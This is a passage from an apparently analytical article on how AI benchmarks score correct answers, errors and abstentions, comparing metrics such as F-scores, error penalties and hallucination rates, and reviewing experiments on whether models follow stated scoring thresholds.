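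The paired results also show a failure that has little to do with missing knowledge. When the right answer was available, Astra chose it for about 34% of the questions, chose a wrong one for 3% and abstained on the rest. Removing the right answers raised its abstentions by 11 percentage points and its wrong answers by 23. On net, about two-thirds of the questions Astra had answered correctly switched to wrong answers rather than abstentions. Astra may have learned the right answers to those questions and still selected the next best option, or it may have been selecting the most plausible option all along.

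Astra's many false abstentions are harder to judge. When the right answer was available and Astra answered, it was right about 92% of the time, so it may have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. If so, many of those abstentions would be correct under a model-based standard. Forcing Astra to answer those questions would help show whether this is true, but the experiment didn't do so.

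The paper's recall formula makes the scores harder to compare with those of other benchmarks. It adds wrong answers given when the right one was available to the denominator:

recall = justified abstentions ÷ (justified abstentions + all wrong answers)

If a model doesn't know an answer that is among the options, this formula lowers its recall when it guesses wrong and its precision when it abstains, so only a correct guess avoids a penalty. AbstentionBench's recall doesn't have this problem because it uses only questions that call for abstention.

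No Arctic scientist reviewed the questions, so nobody knows how many contain errors. If an answer marked wrong is right, a good response would be scored as a false commitment. The study also used a single prompt with an explicit option to abstain, and models might abstain less often when the prompt doesn't offer that option.

### Noticing that something is missing, then answering anyway

A model can also fail by expressing doubt in its reasoning but not in its final answer. On the ladder question from AbstentionBench, s1.1's reasoning included several statements that the problem didn't give the ladder's length. The model then tried lengths of 5 and 6 metres, found that neither led to one of the options, and chose 6√2 metres per second without mentioning any doubt. Kirichenko and colleagues found that reasoning often contained such doubts when the final answer did not.

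Gu and colleagues measured how common this is on questions with missing information, most of them mathematical or medical. A judge model read each model's reasoning and recorded whether it recognized that something was missing. In their data, recall is then the product of two rates:

recall = share of questions where the model noticed the problem × share of those where it then abstained

| Model | Noticed the problem | Abstained after noticing | Recall |
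|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 45.3% | 41.1% | 18.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 52.9% | 40.0% | 21.1% |

If either model had abstained every time it detected the problem, its recall would have more than doubled. In a wider comparison that included proprietary models, Gu and colleagues found that models abstained on only 18.6% to 41.4% of questions with missing information, even though they solved most of the complete questions.

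However, doubt in the reasoning doesn't always mean that the model has recognized an unanswerable question. When Kirichenko and colleagues let their grader read the reasoning as well as the final answer, recall rose but precision fell, so models must express similar doubts about answerable questions. The figures from Gu and colleagues cover only questions with something missing. A benchmark should also report how often models "notice" a problem in complete questions, since a model that doubts everything would appear to notice every real gap.

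Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly*, gave five open reasoning models mathematics problems made unanswerable, for instance by deleting a key fact or the question itself. The prompt told the models to reply "I don't know" if a problem lacked sufficient information, but they abstained on between 17% and 54% of these problems. In some failures, the model invented an answer. In others, it kept returning to the same difficulty until it reached the limit of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words). These unfinished responses are neither answers nor abstentions, and they need their own label because they give the user no information, false or true.

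Liu and colleagues then interrupted the failed attempts at various points in the reasoning and asked for an immediate answer. More than half of the unfinished attempts produced "I don't know" at least once. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because each attempt could be interrupted many times and a single abstention was enough to count.

Their other test is more convincing. They trained a simple classifier to tell answerable from unanswerable problems using the numbers the model computes internally while it reasons. By the end of the reasoning, the classifier was right more than 80% of the time for most of the models. Since the test included both kinds of problem, labeling every problem unanswerable would not have helped. However, the classifier may have picked up traces of how the researchers edited the problems, and finding a signal doesn't show that the model can use it.

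*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) found the same weakness in newer open models. The study compared reasoning models from six families with instruction-tuned versions. The reasoning models were less reliable at abstaining than at answering, while the reverse was true of the instruction-tuned versions. When information was missing, the reasoning models typically identified the gap within the first quarter of their reasoning but continued reasoning anyway.

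On a small sample of the same questions, the 83 participants whose results Tsvilodub and colleagues analysed recognized unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models, and they spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. But the participants had an easier task, because they first chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable", after seeing examples of both, while the models had to write a full response. The models' prompt did include a warning that information might be missing.

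Getting models to act on what they notice can also make them decline more questions they should answer. After Gu and colleagues trained the DeepSeek model to judge whether a question was answerable before trying to solve it, its recall rose from 18.6% to 88.5%. But its over-abstention rate also rose, from zero to 7.6%, and its accuracy on complete questions fell from 91.8% to 86.8%.

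## Points for correct answers, errors and abstentions

Whether Gu and colleagues' training improved their model depends on how harmful a wrong answer is compared with a missing one. Precision and recall do not include this comparison. A scoring rule makes it explicit by assigning points to correct answers, errors and abstentions.

### When answering pays

In the simplest rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and an error costs L points. If a model has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is:

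p − L × (1 − p)

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays when this is above zero, which means that:

p > L ÷ (1 + L)

The right-hand side is the threshold, t. Here is how it depends on the penalty:

| Error penalty L | Threshold t |
|---|---|
| 0 (plain accuracy) | 0% |
| 1/3 | 25% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 9 | 90% |

A benchmark can create the same threshold by rewarding abstentions instead of penalizing errors. If a correct answer earns 1 point, an error 0 and an abstention t, then an answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p, and answering scores higher on average than abstaining when p is above t. Kalai and colleagues show that the two versions are the same score on different scales. Subtracting t from each score and dividing by 1 − t converts the reward version into the penalty version. With a threshold of 75%, an abstention goes from 0.75 to 0, an error goes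 from 0 to −3, and a correct answer stays at 1.

Any two models therefore rank the same way under both versions, but the reward version can make a model look better. A model that abstains on every question scores 0 in the penalty version and 75% in the reward version. Kalai and colleagues used rewards in their experiment because the incentive is easier to understand. They trace the general approach to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow on the trade-off between errors and rejections in recognition systems.

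The score depends on both how much a model knows and how well it judges its chances of being right. Suppose L is 3 and a model believes it has an 80% chance of being right on each question in a set, but its real chance is 60%. It will answer, because 80% is above the 75% threshold, and lose an average of 0.6 points per question. A model with the same knowledge that estimated its chances accurately would abstain and lose nothing.

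Even a small penalty can change which version of a model looks better. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, in which a model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree, lowered accuracy for all four models they tested. With a penalty of 1, it raised every score, even though the prompt didn't mention the penalty:

| Model | Score at L = 1 without the safeguard | With the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
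| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.02 | 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

These scores and the accuracy figures imply that the safeguard removed about 19 wrong answers and 10 right ones per 100 questions for Gemini 3 Pro, so it was worth using at any penalty above about 0.5. For the other three models, the break-even penalty was about 0.2 to 0.4.

### Negative marking in exams

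Some multiple-choice exams discourage guessing with negative marking. If a question has n options, a wrong answer loses 1/(n − 1) of a point. With four options the penalty is a third of a point, so a random guess has an expected score of ¼ − ¾ × ⅓, which is zero.

Putting this penalty into the formula gives a threshold of 1/n, the chance that a random guess is correct. Negative marking therefore removes the reward for blind guessing but still rewards answering when the chance of being right is only slightly better than random. Someone who can rule out one of four options has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains an average of 0.11 points by answering.

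The formula doesn't help set a penalty for questions without answer options, because the penalty shrinks as the number of possible answers grows. If a benchmark treated a question about a stranger's birthday as having 365 options, it would deduct 1/364 of a point for a wrong date.

*Check The Scoreboard* (2026) applied negative marking and several other exam rules to 31 language models, using questions that ranged from grade-school science to graduate-level subjects. The ranking under negative marking stayed close to the ranking by accuracy. One likely reason is that models rarely abstained on the two easier sets of questions. If a model never abstains, its score depends only on its accuracy:

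score = accuracy − L × (1 − accuracy)

A penalty for errors can change the order of two models only if at least one of them abstains. In this study, Cohere's Command-R+ often abstained, while the GPT models rarely did.

The same paper tested confidence-based marking, in which the model answers every question and states one of three levels of confidence. The last column follows from comparing the expected scores:

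| Stated confidence | If right | If wrong | Best choice if the chance of being right is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | +1 | 0 | Below 67% |
| Medium | +2 | −2 | 67% to 80% |
| High | +3 | −6 | Above 80% |

This rule provides more information than a single threshold, but a low-confidence answer can never lose points, so models still benefit from guessing. Its ranking was also close to the ranking by accuracy.

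Elimination scoring changed the ranking more. In one version, the model crosses out the options it believes are wrong. On a question with n options, it earns 1/(n − 1) points for each wrong option it removes and loses 1 point if it removes the right one. Crossing out an option therefore raises its expected score when that option has less than a 1/n chance of being right. A model that correctly narrows four options to two earns two-thirds of a point.

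### What SimpleQA's F-score rewards

SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified don't subtract points for errors. They use an F-score, the harmonic mean of accuracy and attempted accuracy, where attempted accuracy is the share of attempted questions that the model got right. For c correct answers, A attempted questions and N questions in total, the formula simplifies to:

F = 2c ÷ (N + A)

A wrong answer lowers F because it adds 1 to A, while an abstention leaves the formula unchanged. To find the threshold, suppose that a model attempts one more question and has a probability p of being right. Its expected F-score becomes:

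2(c + p) ÷ (N + A + 1)

Another guess raises the expected F-score when its chance of being right, p, is greater than c ÷ (N + A), which is half of F. Since F can't be more than 100%, this threshold can't be more than 50%, and it is usually much lower. In the results that Haas and colleagues published in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest F-score, 55.6%, so another guess would help if it had more than a 27.8% chance of being right. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had the lowest, 11.1%, so its threshold was about 5.6%.

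The F-score therefore gives the least knowledgeable models the strongest incentive to guess. This is hard to justify, because a wrong date does a user the same harm whichever model supplied it.

The threshold for each question also depends on the rest of the benchmark. Late in building SimpleQA Verified, Haas and colleagues removed 73 questions that several leading models had all answered correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score fell from 58.4% to 55.6%, and its threshold fell from 29.2% to 27.8%, although the remaining questions had not changed.

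Claude Opus 4 answered 19.2% of the questions correctly, got 16.3% wrong and abstained on the other 64.5%, for an F-score of 28.3%. If it had guessed on all the questions it declined and got a fifth of them right, its F-score would have risen to 32.1%, but its wrong answers would have more than quadrupled, to 67.9% of all questions.

*Jais 3* (2026) reports a similar result for a family of Arabic-focused models from Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence and its partners. With high reasoning effort, the six models abstained on most of the SimpleQA Verified questions they didn't get right. With low effort, they almost never abstained, and every model's F-score rose.

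### Rescoring SimpleQA Verified

Haas and colleagues' figures are enough to calculate what each model would have scored with an error penalty. The table shows eight of their 13 models, with a model that always abstains for comparison. Scores are per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | F-score | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 | −75.5 |
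| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 | −80.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 51.9 | 3.9 | −91.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 39.9 | −19.7 | −138.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 | −29.7 |
| GPT-5 mini | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 | 24.6 | −5.8 | −52.0 |
| o4-mini | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 | 23.4 | −50.5 | −197.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12.5 | 21.4 | 66.1 | 18.7 | −8.9 | −51.7 |
| Always abstains | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

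Claude Opus 4 ranks seventh of the 13 models by F-score, fourth with a penalty of 1 and first with a penalty of 3. It ranks above Gemini 2.5 Pro when the penalty exceeds about 1.3.

At a penalty of 3, however, all 13 models do worse than one that always abstains. A model scores above zero only if its attempted accuracy is above the 75% threshold, and the highest in this test was Gemini 2.5 Pro's, at 55.9%.

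These scores don't show how well the models could do at a penalty of 3, because their prompts didn't mention one. The models might have abstained more if the prompts had. The results are also from 2025, and *Jais 3* reports an F-score of 75.2% for Gemini 3.8 Flash on the same questions.

Larger penalties also make the scores noisier. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error for Gemini 2.5 Pro is about 6 points at a penalty of 1 and about 12 at a penalty of 3. The order of the top four models at a penalty of 1 is therefore uncertain, but Claude Opus 4's lead over Gemini 2.5 Pro at a penalty of 3 is too large to be due to chance.

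### AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience builds an error penalty of 1 into its headline score. For c correct answers, p partially correct ones, i incorrect ones and a abstentions, Jackson and colleagues define the Omniscience Index as:

index = 100 × (c − i) ÷ (c + p + i + a)

The score runs from −100 to 100, and zero means that the model gave as many right answers as wrong ones. The prompt tells the model that it should answer only if it is confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, but it doesn't mention the size of the penalty for a wrong answer. Partially correct answers and abstentions count only in the denominator.

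Only three of the 36 models in the first results, in November 2025, scored above zero. Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8. Grok 4 and GPT-5 (at its high setting) were more accurate, at 39% compared with 36% for Claude, but they lost more points for errors. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model that abstained on every question would have come fourth. They add that this is rare in practice, since the most cautious model attempted 42% of the questions and the next most cautious 65%.

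The low scores partly reflect how Jackson and colleagues chose the questions. They tested candidate questions on models from many companies and used the results to keep the benchmark hard. Adding easy questions would have raised every model's score without making any model more reliable, so a score of zero has no special meaning outside this set of questions.

AA-Omniscience also reports a hallucination rate:

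hallucination rate = i ÷ (p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the responses that were not fully correct. It is easy to mistake for the share of all answers that are wrong. A model that answers every question and gets 90% right has a hallucination rate of 100%, because the other 10% are all wrong answers rather than abstentions or partial answers.

The lowest rates have fallen considerably. In its launch article, Artificial Analysis (2025) described Llama 3.1 405B's 51% as one of the lowest. On an earlier version of its results page, Grok 4.20 had the lowest rate, 17%, and GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy, 57%. The current page covers version 1.1 of the benchmark, for which Artificial Analysis calls the index a "Net Score". Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest rate, 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11% and Command A+ at 14%. These figures may not be strictly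 comparable with the earlier ones because the benchmark version changed.

A hallucination rate has to be read alongside accuracy. With no partially correct answers, a model with a 4% rate would have a net score of about 58 if it answered 60% of the questions correctly, but about 6 if it answered 10% correctly.

*Jais 3* gives both figures for a range of 2026 models on AA-Omniscience, which makes it possible to calculate their net scores. These assume that every response was correct, incorrect or an abstention:

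| Model | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 64.2% | 46.0% | 47.7 | 14.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 70.5% | 94.4% | 42.7 | −13.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 44.3% | 54.5% | 14.0 | −46.7 |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | 25.7% | 17.5% | 12.7 | −13.3 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 17.0% | 8.4% | 10.0 | −4.0 |
| Jais 3 (375B) | 20.5% | 17.4% | 6.7 | −21.0 |

All six models score above zero at a penalty of 1, but some others in the same test do not, including Qwen3.5-397B at about −23. The Jais team used a different grader from Artificial Analysis, so its results may not match the official ones. MiniMax-M3 has the lowest hallucination rate of the six and the lowest accuracy. GPT-5.6 Sol has by far the highest hallucination rate but ranks second at a penalty of 1, because it answers enough questions correctly that comparatively few are left to get wrong.

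### How the hallucination rate rewards silence

If the hallucination rate is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus abstentions, a model can't lower it by answering a question it would otherwise have declined, even if it is certain to be right. Suppose a model gives 17 wrong answers and abstains on 40 questions, so its rate is 17/57, or 30%. If it then answers seven of those 40 questions correctly, the rate rises to 17/50, or 34%, although the model has become more useful and made no new errors.

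The effect can be extreme. On SimpleQA Verified, *Jais 3* reports a "non-hallucination rate", which is 100% minus the share of non-correct responses that are errors. The largest Jais model scored 93.5% and Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0%. The other published figures imply these results per 100 questions:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais 3 (375B) | 3.0 | 6.3 | 90.7 | 32% |
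| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 75.2 | 24.8 | 0 | 75% |

The Jais model declined nine out of ten questions and got about two-thirds of the rest wrong. Gemini made about four times as many errors but gave 25 times as many correct answers, and it scored higher at both L = 1 and L = 3. The Jais team acknowledges that its models trade coverage for reliability, but in this case the model gained little reliability in the answers it gave.

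The problem can persist when a benchmark combines the rate with accuracy. According to the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, AA-Omniscience accuracy makes up 10% of the total score in version 5.0 of Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, a broader ranking of models, and the non-hallucination rate makes up 5%. A model that always abstained would earn 5 of these 15 points, the same as a model that answered everything and got half right.

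A model can even raise its combined score by withholding correct answers. If it answers everything and gets 70% right, it earns 7 points for accuracy and none for its non-hallucination rate. If, out of every 100 questions, it instead abstains on ten that it would have answered correctly, it earns 6 points for accuracy and 1.25 for non-hallucination. It would gain more by withholding wrong answers. The net score doesn't reward withholding correct answers, since it falls by a full point for each one withheld.

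### Attempted accuracy and the hedging rate in FACTS

For the memory questions in Google's FACTS suite, Cheng and colleagues report accuracy, attempted accuracy, an F-score and a "hedging rate". Despite its name, the hedging rate has nothing to do with words of doubt. It is the share of questions that the grader marks as not attempted, so it mostly measures abstention. These are the results for six of the 15 models:

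| Model | Accuracy | Attempted accuracy | Hedging rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 76.4% | 77.6% | 1.4% | 77.0 |
| o3 | 57.0% | 58.2% | 1.9% | 57.6 |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 64.3% | 13.3% | 59.7 |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 48.7% | 11.3% | 45.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 35.5% | 14.0% | 32.8 |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 49.6% | 67.6% | 24.2 |

Cheng and colleagues point out that accuracy rewards guessing while attempted accuracy rewards abstaining, and they compare o3 with GPT-5 as an example. GPT-5 abstained far more often. Per 100 questions, it gave about one fewer correct answer than o3 and ten fewer wrong ones, which put it ahead on attempted accuracy and F-score. It would also have led with one point deducted for each wrong answer, by roughly 25 points to 16.

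Attempted accuracy looks less useful in the case of GPT-5 mini. The model ranks 14th of the 15 models by accuracy but seventh by attempted accuracy, ahead of GPT-5.1, which answered more than twice as many questions correctly.

Attempting one more question raises attempted accuracy, on average, only if the model's chance of being right is higher than its current attempted accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro's attempted accuracy is above 75%, so answering a question it was 75% sure of would lower its score on average. The best strategy is to answer only the question the model is surest of, just as the best way to maximize precision in a long answer is to include only the surest claim.

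A low hedging rate is desirable in a model that knows nearly everything but undesirable in one that knows very little. The rate also doesn't show which questions the model declined. It is most useful for explaining the other figures. For example, GPT-5 mini's rate falls from 67.6% on the memory questions to 22.5% on the separate set of search questions, which suggests that it abstains mainly when it lacks information.

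### What different policies earn

To compare the metrics directly, imagine a model facing 100 questions. It has a 95% chance of being right on 20 of them, a 60% chance on 40 and a 10% chance on the remaining 40. It knows these probabilities and can follow any of these policies:

- It always guesses.
- It always abstains.
- It answers only the 20 easiest questions.
- It answers the 60 questions on which it is more likely right than wrong.
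- It lists three candidates for every question without choosing one. Suppose that 66 of the lists contain the right answer.

A lenient grader would accept those 66 lists, while SimpleQA Verified's rule would count all 100 as not attempted.

| Policy | Right | Wrong | Attempted accuracy | F-score | Score at L = 1 | Score at L = 3 | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always guess | 47 | 53 | 47% | 47 | −6 | −112 | 100% |
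| Always abstain | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Answer the 20 easiest | 19 | 1 | 95% | 32 | 18 | 16 | 1% |
| Answer the 60 likeliest | 43 | 17 | 72% | 54 | 26 | −8 | 30% |
| List candidates, lenient grader | 66 | 34 | 66% | 66 | 32 | −36 | 100% |
| List candidates, SimpleQA Verified's rule | 0 | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

(Accuracy is the same as the number right, since there are 100 questions.)

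If listing earns no credit, guessing on every question gives the highest accuracy, while answering 60 questions gives both the highest F-score and the highest score under the penalty of 1. The last two agree only because the model's chance of being correct on a question never falls between their thresholds of about 27% and 50%. If it had a 40% chance on some questions, answering them would, on average, raise the F-score but lower the score under the penalty.

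Answering only the 20 easiest questions is over-abstention at a penalty of 1, because the model would gain an expected 8 points by answering the next 40. At a penalty of 3 it is the best policy, because the model's 60% chance of getting each of those 40 right is below the 75% threshold for answering. Attempted accuracy and the hallucination rate are both better under this policy than when the model answers all 60 questions, even if errors do little harm. The hallucination rate is best when the model answers nothing. A benchmark that reports either measure should also report coverage, so that readers can see how many questions the model answered.

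With a lenient grader, listing several candidate answers beats every other policy on accuracy, the F-score and the score at a penalty of 1. Changing the penalty can't fully fix this, because the problem is what the grader counts as correct. Under SimpleQA Verified's rule, listing earns the same score as abstaining, so a model that lists candidates misses the 26 points it could have earned by committing to its best answers.

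### Who should choose the penalty

The penalty L depends on the consequences of an error, which a benchmark's designers usually can't know. Suppose a correct answer saves someone five minutes of searching and a wrong one wastes 15 minutes, compared with getting no answer. An error does three times as much harm as a correct answer does good, so L should be 3. If the person would check the answer anyway and a wrong one would waste only a minute, L should be 0.2.

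Kalai and colleagues also argue that some errors are more serious than others. In their examples, misstating how many people an elevator can carry is worse than making up what an acronym stands for, and overstating that limit is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. A benchmark with a single penalty treats all these errors as equal. Designers could set a separate penalty for each question, but they would have to judge how harmful each error is, which Kalai and colleagues acknowledge is difficult.

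A penalty of 1 for each error is the usual compromise. Jackson and colleagues chose it to match the reward for a correct answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite the same net score from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Kalai and colleagues consider the 50% confidence threshold this penalty implies arguably better than the 0% threshold of plain accuracy, but not right for every use. Equal weights are easy to explain, but they don't show that an error does exactly as much harm as a correct answer does good.

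Model developers are poorly placed to choose the error penalty for a public ranking, because they could pick one that favors their own model. In the 2025 results for SimpleQA Verified, Google's model scores higher than Anthropic's at any penalty below about 1.3 and lower at any penalty above that. A fairer benchmark would set several penalties before testing any models and report scores under each. An organization deploying a model can then use the penalty that best reflects how harmful errors are in its own use.

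Reporting several penalties takes no extra testing if the prompt doesn't state the penalty. For a fixed set of responses, the score at any penalty is:

score = accuracy − L × error rate

If a benchmark publishes the shares of correct and wrong answers, readers can calculate a model's score for any penalty. These scores are based only on the responses the model gave, so they don't show what it would have scored if it had been more or less cautious.

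### Error against coverage

A curve of error against coverage shows how a model's error rate changes as it answers a larger share of the questions. To draw the curve, researchers get an answer to every question, along with a measure of confidence such as a stated probability or the agreement between repeated answers. They sort the answers from most to least confident, keep the top 10%, then the top 20%, and so on, and plot the share of kept answers that are wrong at each level.

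In the imaginary test above, the curve would pass through an error rate of 5% at 20% coverage, 28% at 60% and 53% at 100%. It shows the best level of coverage for any penalty, which is 60% at a penalty of 1 and 20% at a penalty of 3. If another model had the same accuracy but its confidence was unrelated to whether it was right, its curve would be flat at 53%. Accuracy wouldn't distinguish the two models when both answer everything, but withholding doubtful answers would make the first much more reliable.

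Most published results give only one point on this curve for each model, which can be misleading. In the rescored results for SimpleQA Verified, Claude Opus 4 beat Gemini 2.5 Pro by 46 points at a penalty of 3 because it answered fewer questions. Gemini attempted nearly three times as many and had a slightly lower error rate on those it attempted, 44% compared with 46%. If Gemini's answers had been discarded at random until its coverage matched Claude's, it would have scored about −27, slightly better than Claude's −30.

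To match GPT-5's results on Google's memory questions, o3 would have to withhold about 11 answers per 100 questions, and only about one of those answers was right. Plotting o3's results at different confidence cutoffs would show whether its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones well enough to do that. If so, the two models differ mainly in how cautious they are, and a developer could close the gap by setting a cutoff.

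The curve relies on forced answers, which may differ from the ones a model would give freely. It also depends on the measure of confidence, so two teams could draw different curves for the same model. Summarizing the curve by the area under it reduces it to a single number again, and that number gives weight to levels of coverage nobody would use.

A good curve also shows what a model could achieve with a well-chosen cutoff, but users get the answers it actually gives. A benchmark can show both by marking the model's actual coverage and error rate on the same graph. If the point is above the curve, the model declines the wrong questions. If it is on the curve but far to the right, the model sorts its answers well but gives too many of them for a user who needs a low error rate.

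## Whether models follow the scoring rule

A model can adjust to an error penalty only if it has information about the penalty. When a prompt doesn't mention one, a model that guesses may be answering as if errors carried no penalty, as in most tests. Kalai and colleagues therefore propose what they call an open rubric, a question that states how correct answers, errors and abstentions will be scored.

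### Stating the rule in the question

An open rubric is a line or two added to an existing question. For a threshold of 75%, Kalai and colleagues told the model to abstain if its probability of being correct was below 75%, and stated that an abstention would count as 75% correct. For plain accuracy, the instruction is to never abstain and to make a best guess.

The proposal is meant to test whether a model can adjust how often it abstains when the stakes change. It is also meant to fix the incentives on tests that developers already care about, since anyone can add a scoring line to a mathematics or programming benchmark without writing new questions.

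Stating the rule also makes comparisons between models fairer. GPT-5-mini was less accurate than o4-mini on SimpleQA only when it was free to abstain. When told never to abstain, it cut its abstentions from 63.2% to 1.5%, and its accuracy rose from 16.0% to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%. It gave about 62 more answers per 100 questions, and only about six of them were right, so most of its earlier abstentions had prevented errors. GPT-5-mini can therefore switch from abstaining to guessing on request, but following a threshold is harder because the model also has to judge which answers are likely enough to be right.

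### The experiment with four frontier models

Kalai and colleagues tested thresholds of 0%, 50%, 75% and 90%, which correspond to error penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9. They asked four models all 4,326 SimpleQA questions at the models' default settings, with and without the safeguard that makes a model abstain if two of its answers disagree. At a penalty of 0, where the rule forbids abstaining, models with the safeguard instead chose the better of their two answers.

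These are the scores per question when the prompt stated the rule. The last two columns, which Moon quotes from the same experiment, are without the safeguard:

| Model | L = 0 | L = 0, safeguard | L = 1 | L = 1, safeguard | L = 3 | L = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.55 | −0.05 | −1.50 |
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.30 | −0.31 | −1.34 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.22 | 0.26 | −0.17 | −1.19 |
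| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.14 | 0.17 | −0.20 | −1.01 |

The safeguard had lowered Gemini 3 Pro's ordinary accuracy from 0.71 to 0.61, but when the rule was stated, it raised the model's score at a penalty of 1 from 0.46 to 0.55. It raised every model's score at every penalty, which gives a developer comparing these scores a reason to adopt it.

Two details weaken the case for stating the scoring rule rather than only penalizing errors. A penalty of 1 already made the safeguard worthwhile when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. And the improvement at a penalty of 0 comes from a different procedure, which chooses the better of two answers instead of abstaining. That improvement shows that a developer could keep a version of the safeguard without losing accuracy, but not that abstaining would leave accuracy unchanged.

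Stating the rule helped models that lacked the safeguard. At a penalty of 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. With the safeguard in place, stating the rule added only 0.02 to 0.05 to each of the four models' scores.

The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but not nearly enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero, so abstaining on every question would have scored higher. At a penalty of 9, a score of −1.01 means that the model answered at least 11% of all questions wrong, and Gemini 3 Pro's −1.50 means at least 17%. A model that answered only when it had a 90% chance of being right would get less than 10% of its answers wrong.

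Kalai and colleagues call this overconfidence. That may be right, but a model that judged its chances accurately and ignored the stated threshold would also score below zero. Telling these explanations apart requires looking at how individual decisions change with the threshold.

### Three requirements for following a threshold

Moon sets out what a model needs in order to follow a stated threshold successfully:

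- Abstaining must be an available reply.
- The model must compare the threshold with a probability of being correct.
- It must have a usable estimate of that probability and use it.

A prompt that tells a model how to abstain helps only with the first requirement, yet it can greatly increase abstention. If a benchmark reports only abstention rates, readers could mistake this increase for evidence that the model is following the scoring rule.

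To separate the two, Moon tested 12 checkpoints, which are saved versions of a model from different stages of training. They came from four families of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Moon used Kalai and colleagues' wording for the rule and, in some prompts, added a line limiting the reply to an answer or "I abstain". These are the abstention rates on 500 trivia questions, with three larger or unrelated models for comparison:

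| Model | Rule only, 50% | Rule only, 75% | Rule only, 90% | With added line, 50% | With added line, 75% | With added line, 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 80% | 70% | 68% | 97% | 97% | 98% |
| Tulu 3 8B | 8% | 4% | 3% | 82% | 76% | 78% |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5% | 6% | 5% | 95% | 94% | 94% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 12% | 10% | 8% | 92% | 93% | 94% |
| Mean of the 12 checkpoints | 24% | 20% | 19% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
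| Mistral 7B | 28% | 32% | 29% | 50% | 49% | 50% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 17% | 19% | 63% | 66% | 66% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 17% | 16% | 14% | 38% | 40% | 41% |

At the 75% threshold, the added line raised average abstention from 20% to 91%. With that line, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered abstention by 0.8 percentage points. Without it, the same change lowered abstention by 5.5 points, though a stricter threshold should raise it.

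Abstention was already at 93%, so it could not rise much. The rates for Mistral, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4 could have risen much more, but they rose by no more than 3.4 points. Other changes in wording affected abstention far more than the threshold did. Two paraphrases of the 75% rule produced abstention rates of 35% and 10%, and asking the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know, with no threshold, produced 55%.

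### Checking decisions across thresholds

Average rates can hide inconsistency on individual questions, so Moon also checked whether each model's decisions were consistent across thresholds. If a model declines a question at a 50% threshold, it should estimate its chance of being right at less than 50%, so it should also decline that question at 90%. A model that declines at the lower threshold and answers at the higher one can't be applying the rule to a fixed estimate.

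Under the rule alone, the 12 checkpoints reversed in this way on an average of 13.5% of questions across five thresholds. The share ranged from 1.4% to 40.1% and was highest for OLMo 3. Some of these reversals may be noise, or the stated threshold may have changed how confident the model was. A low share isn't evidence of compliance either. OLMo 2, for example, reversed on at most 2.5% of questions, mainly because it answered nearly all of them at every threshold.

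With the "I abstain" line, reversals in this check fell to between 0.2% and 7.6% of questions. The flat abstention rates could therefore come from models that apply the rule but underestimate their accuracy, putting their chance of being right below 50% on almost every question. OLMo 3 declined 483 of the 500 questions at the 50% threshold, and when it had to answer those questions, it was right 32% of the time.

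Moon tested the second requirement more directly by supplying the probability. The prompt gave the model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was correct, and the scoring rule, then asked whether to answer or abstain. At a stated probability of 70%, a model following the rule should answer under a 50% threshold and abstain under a 90% one. The checkpoints averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly.

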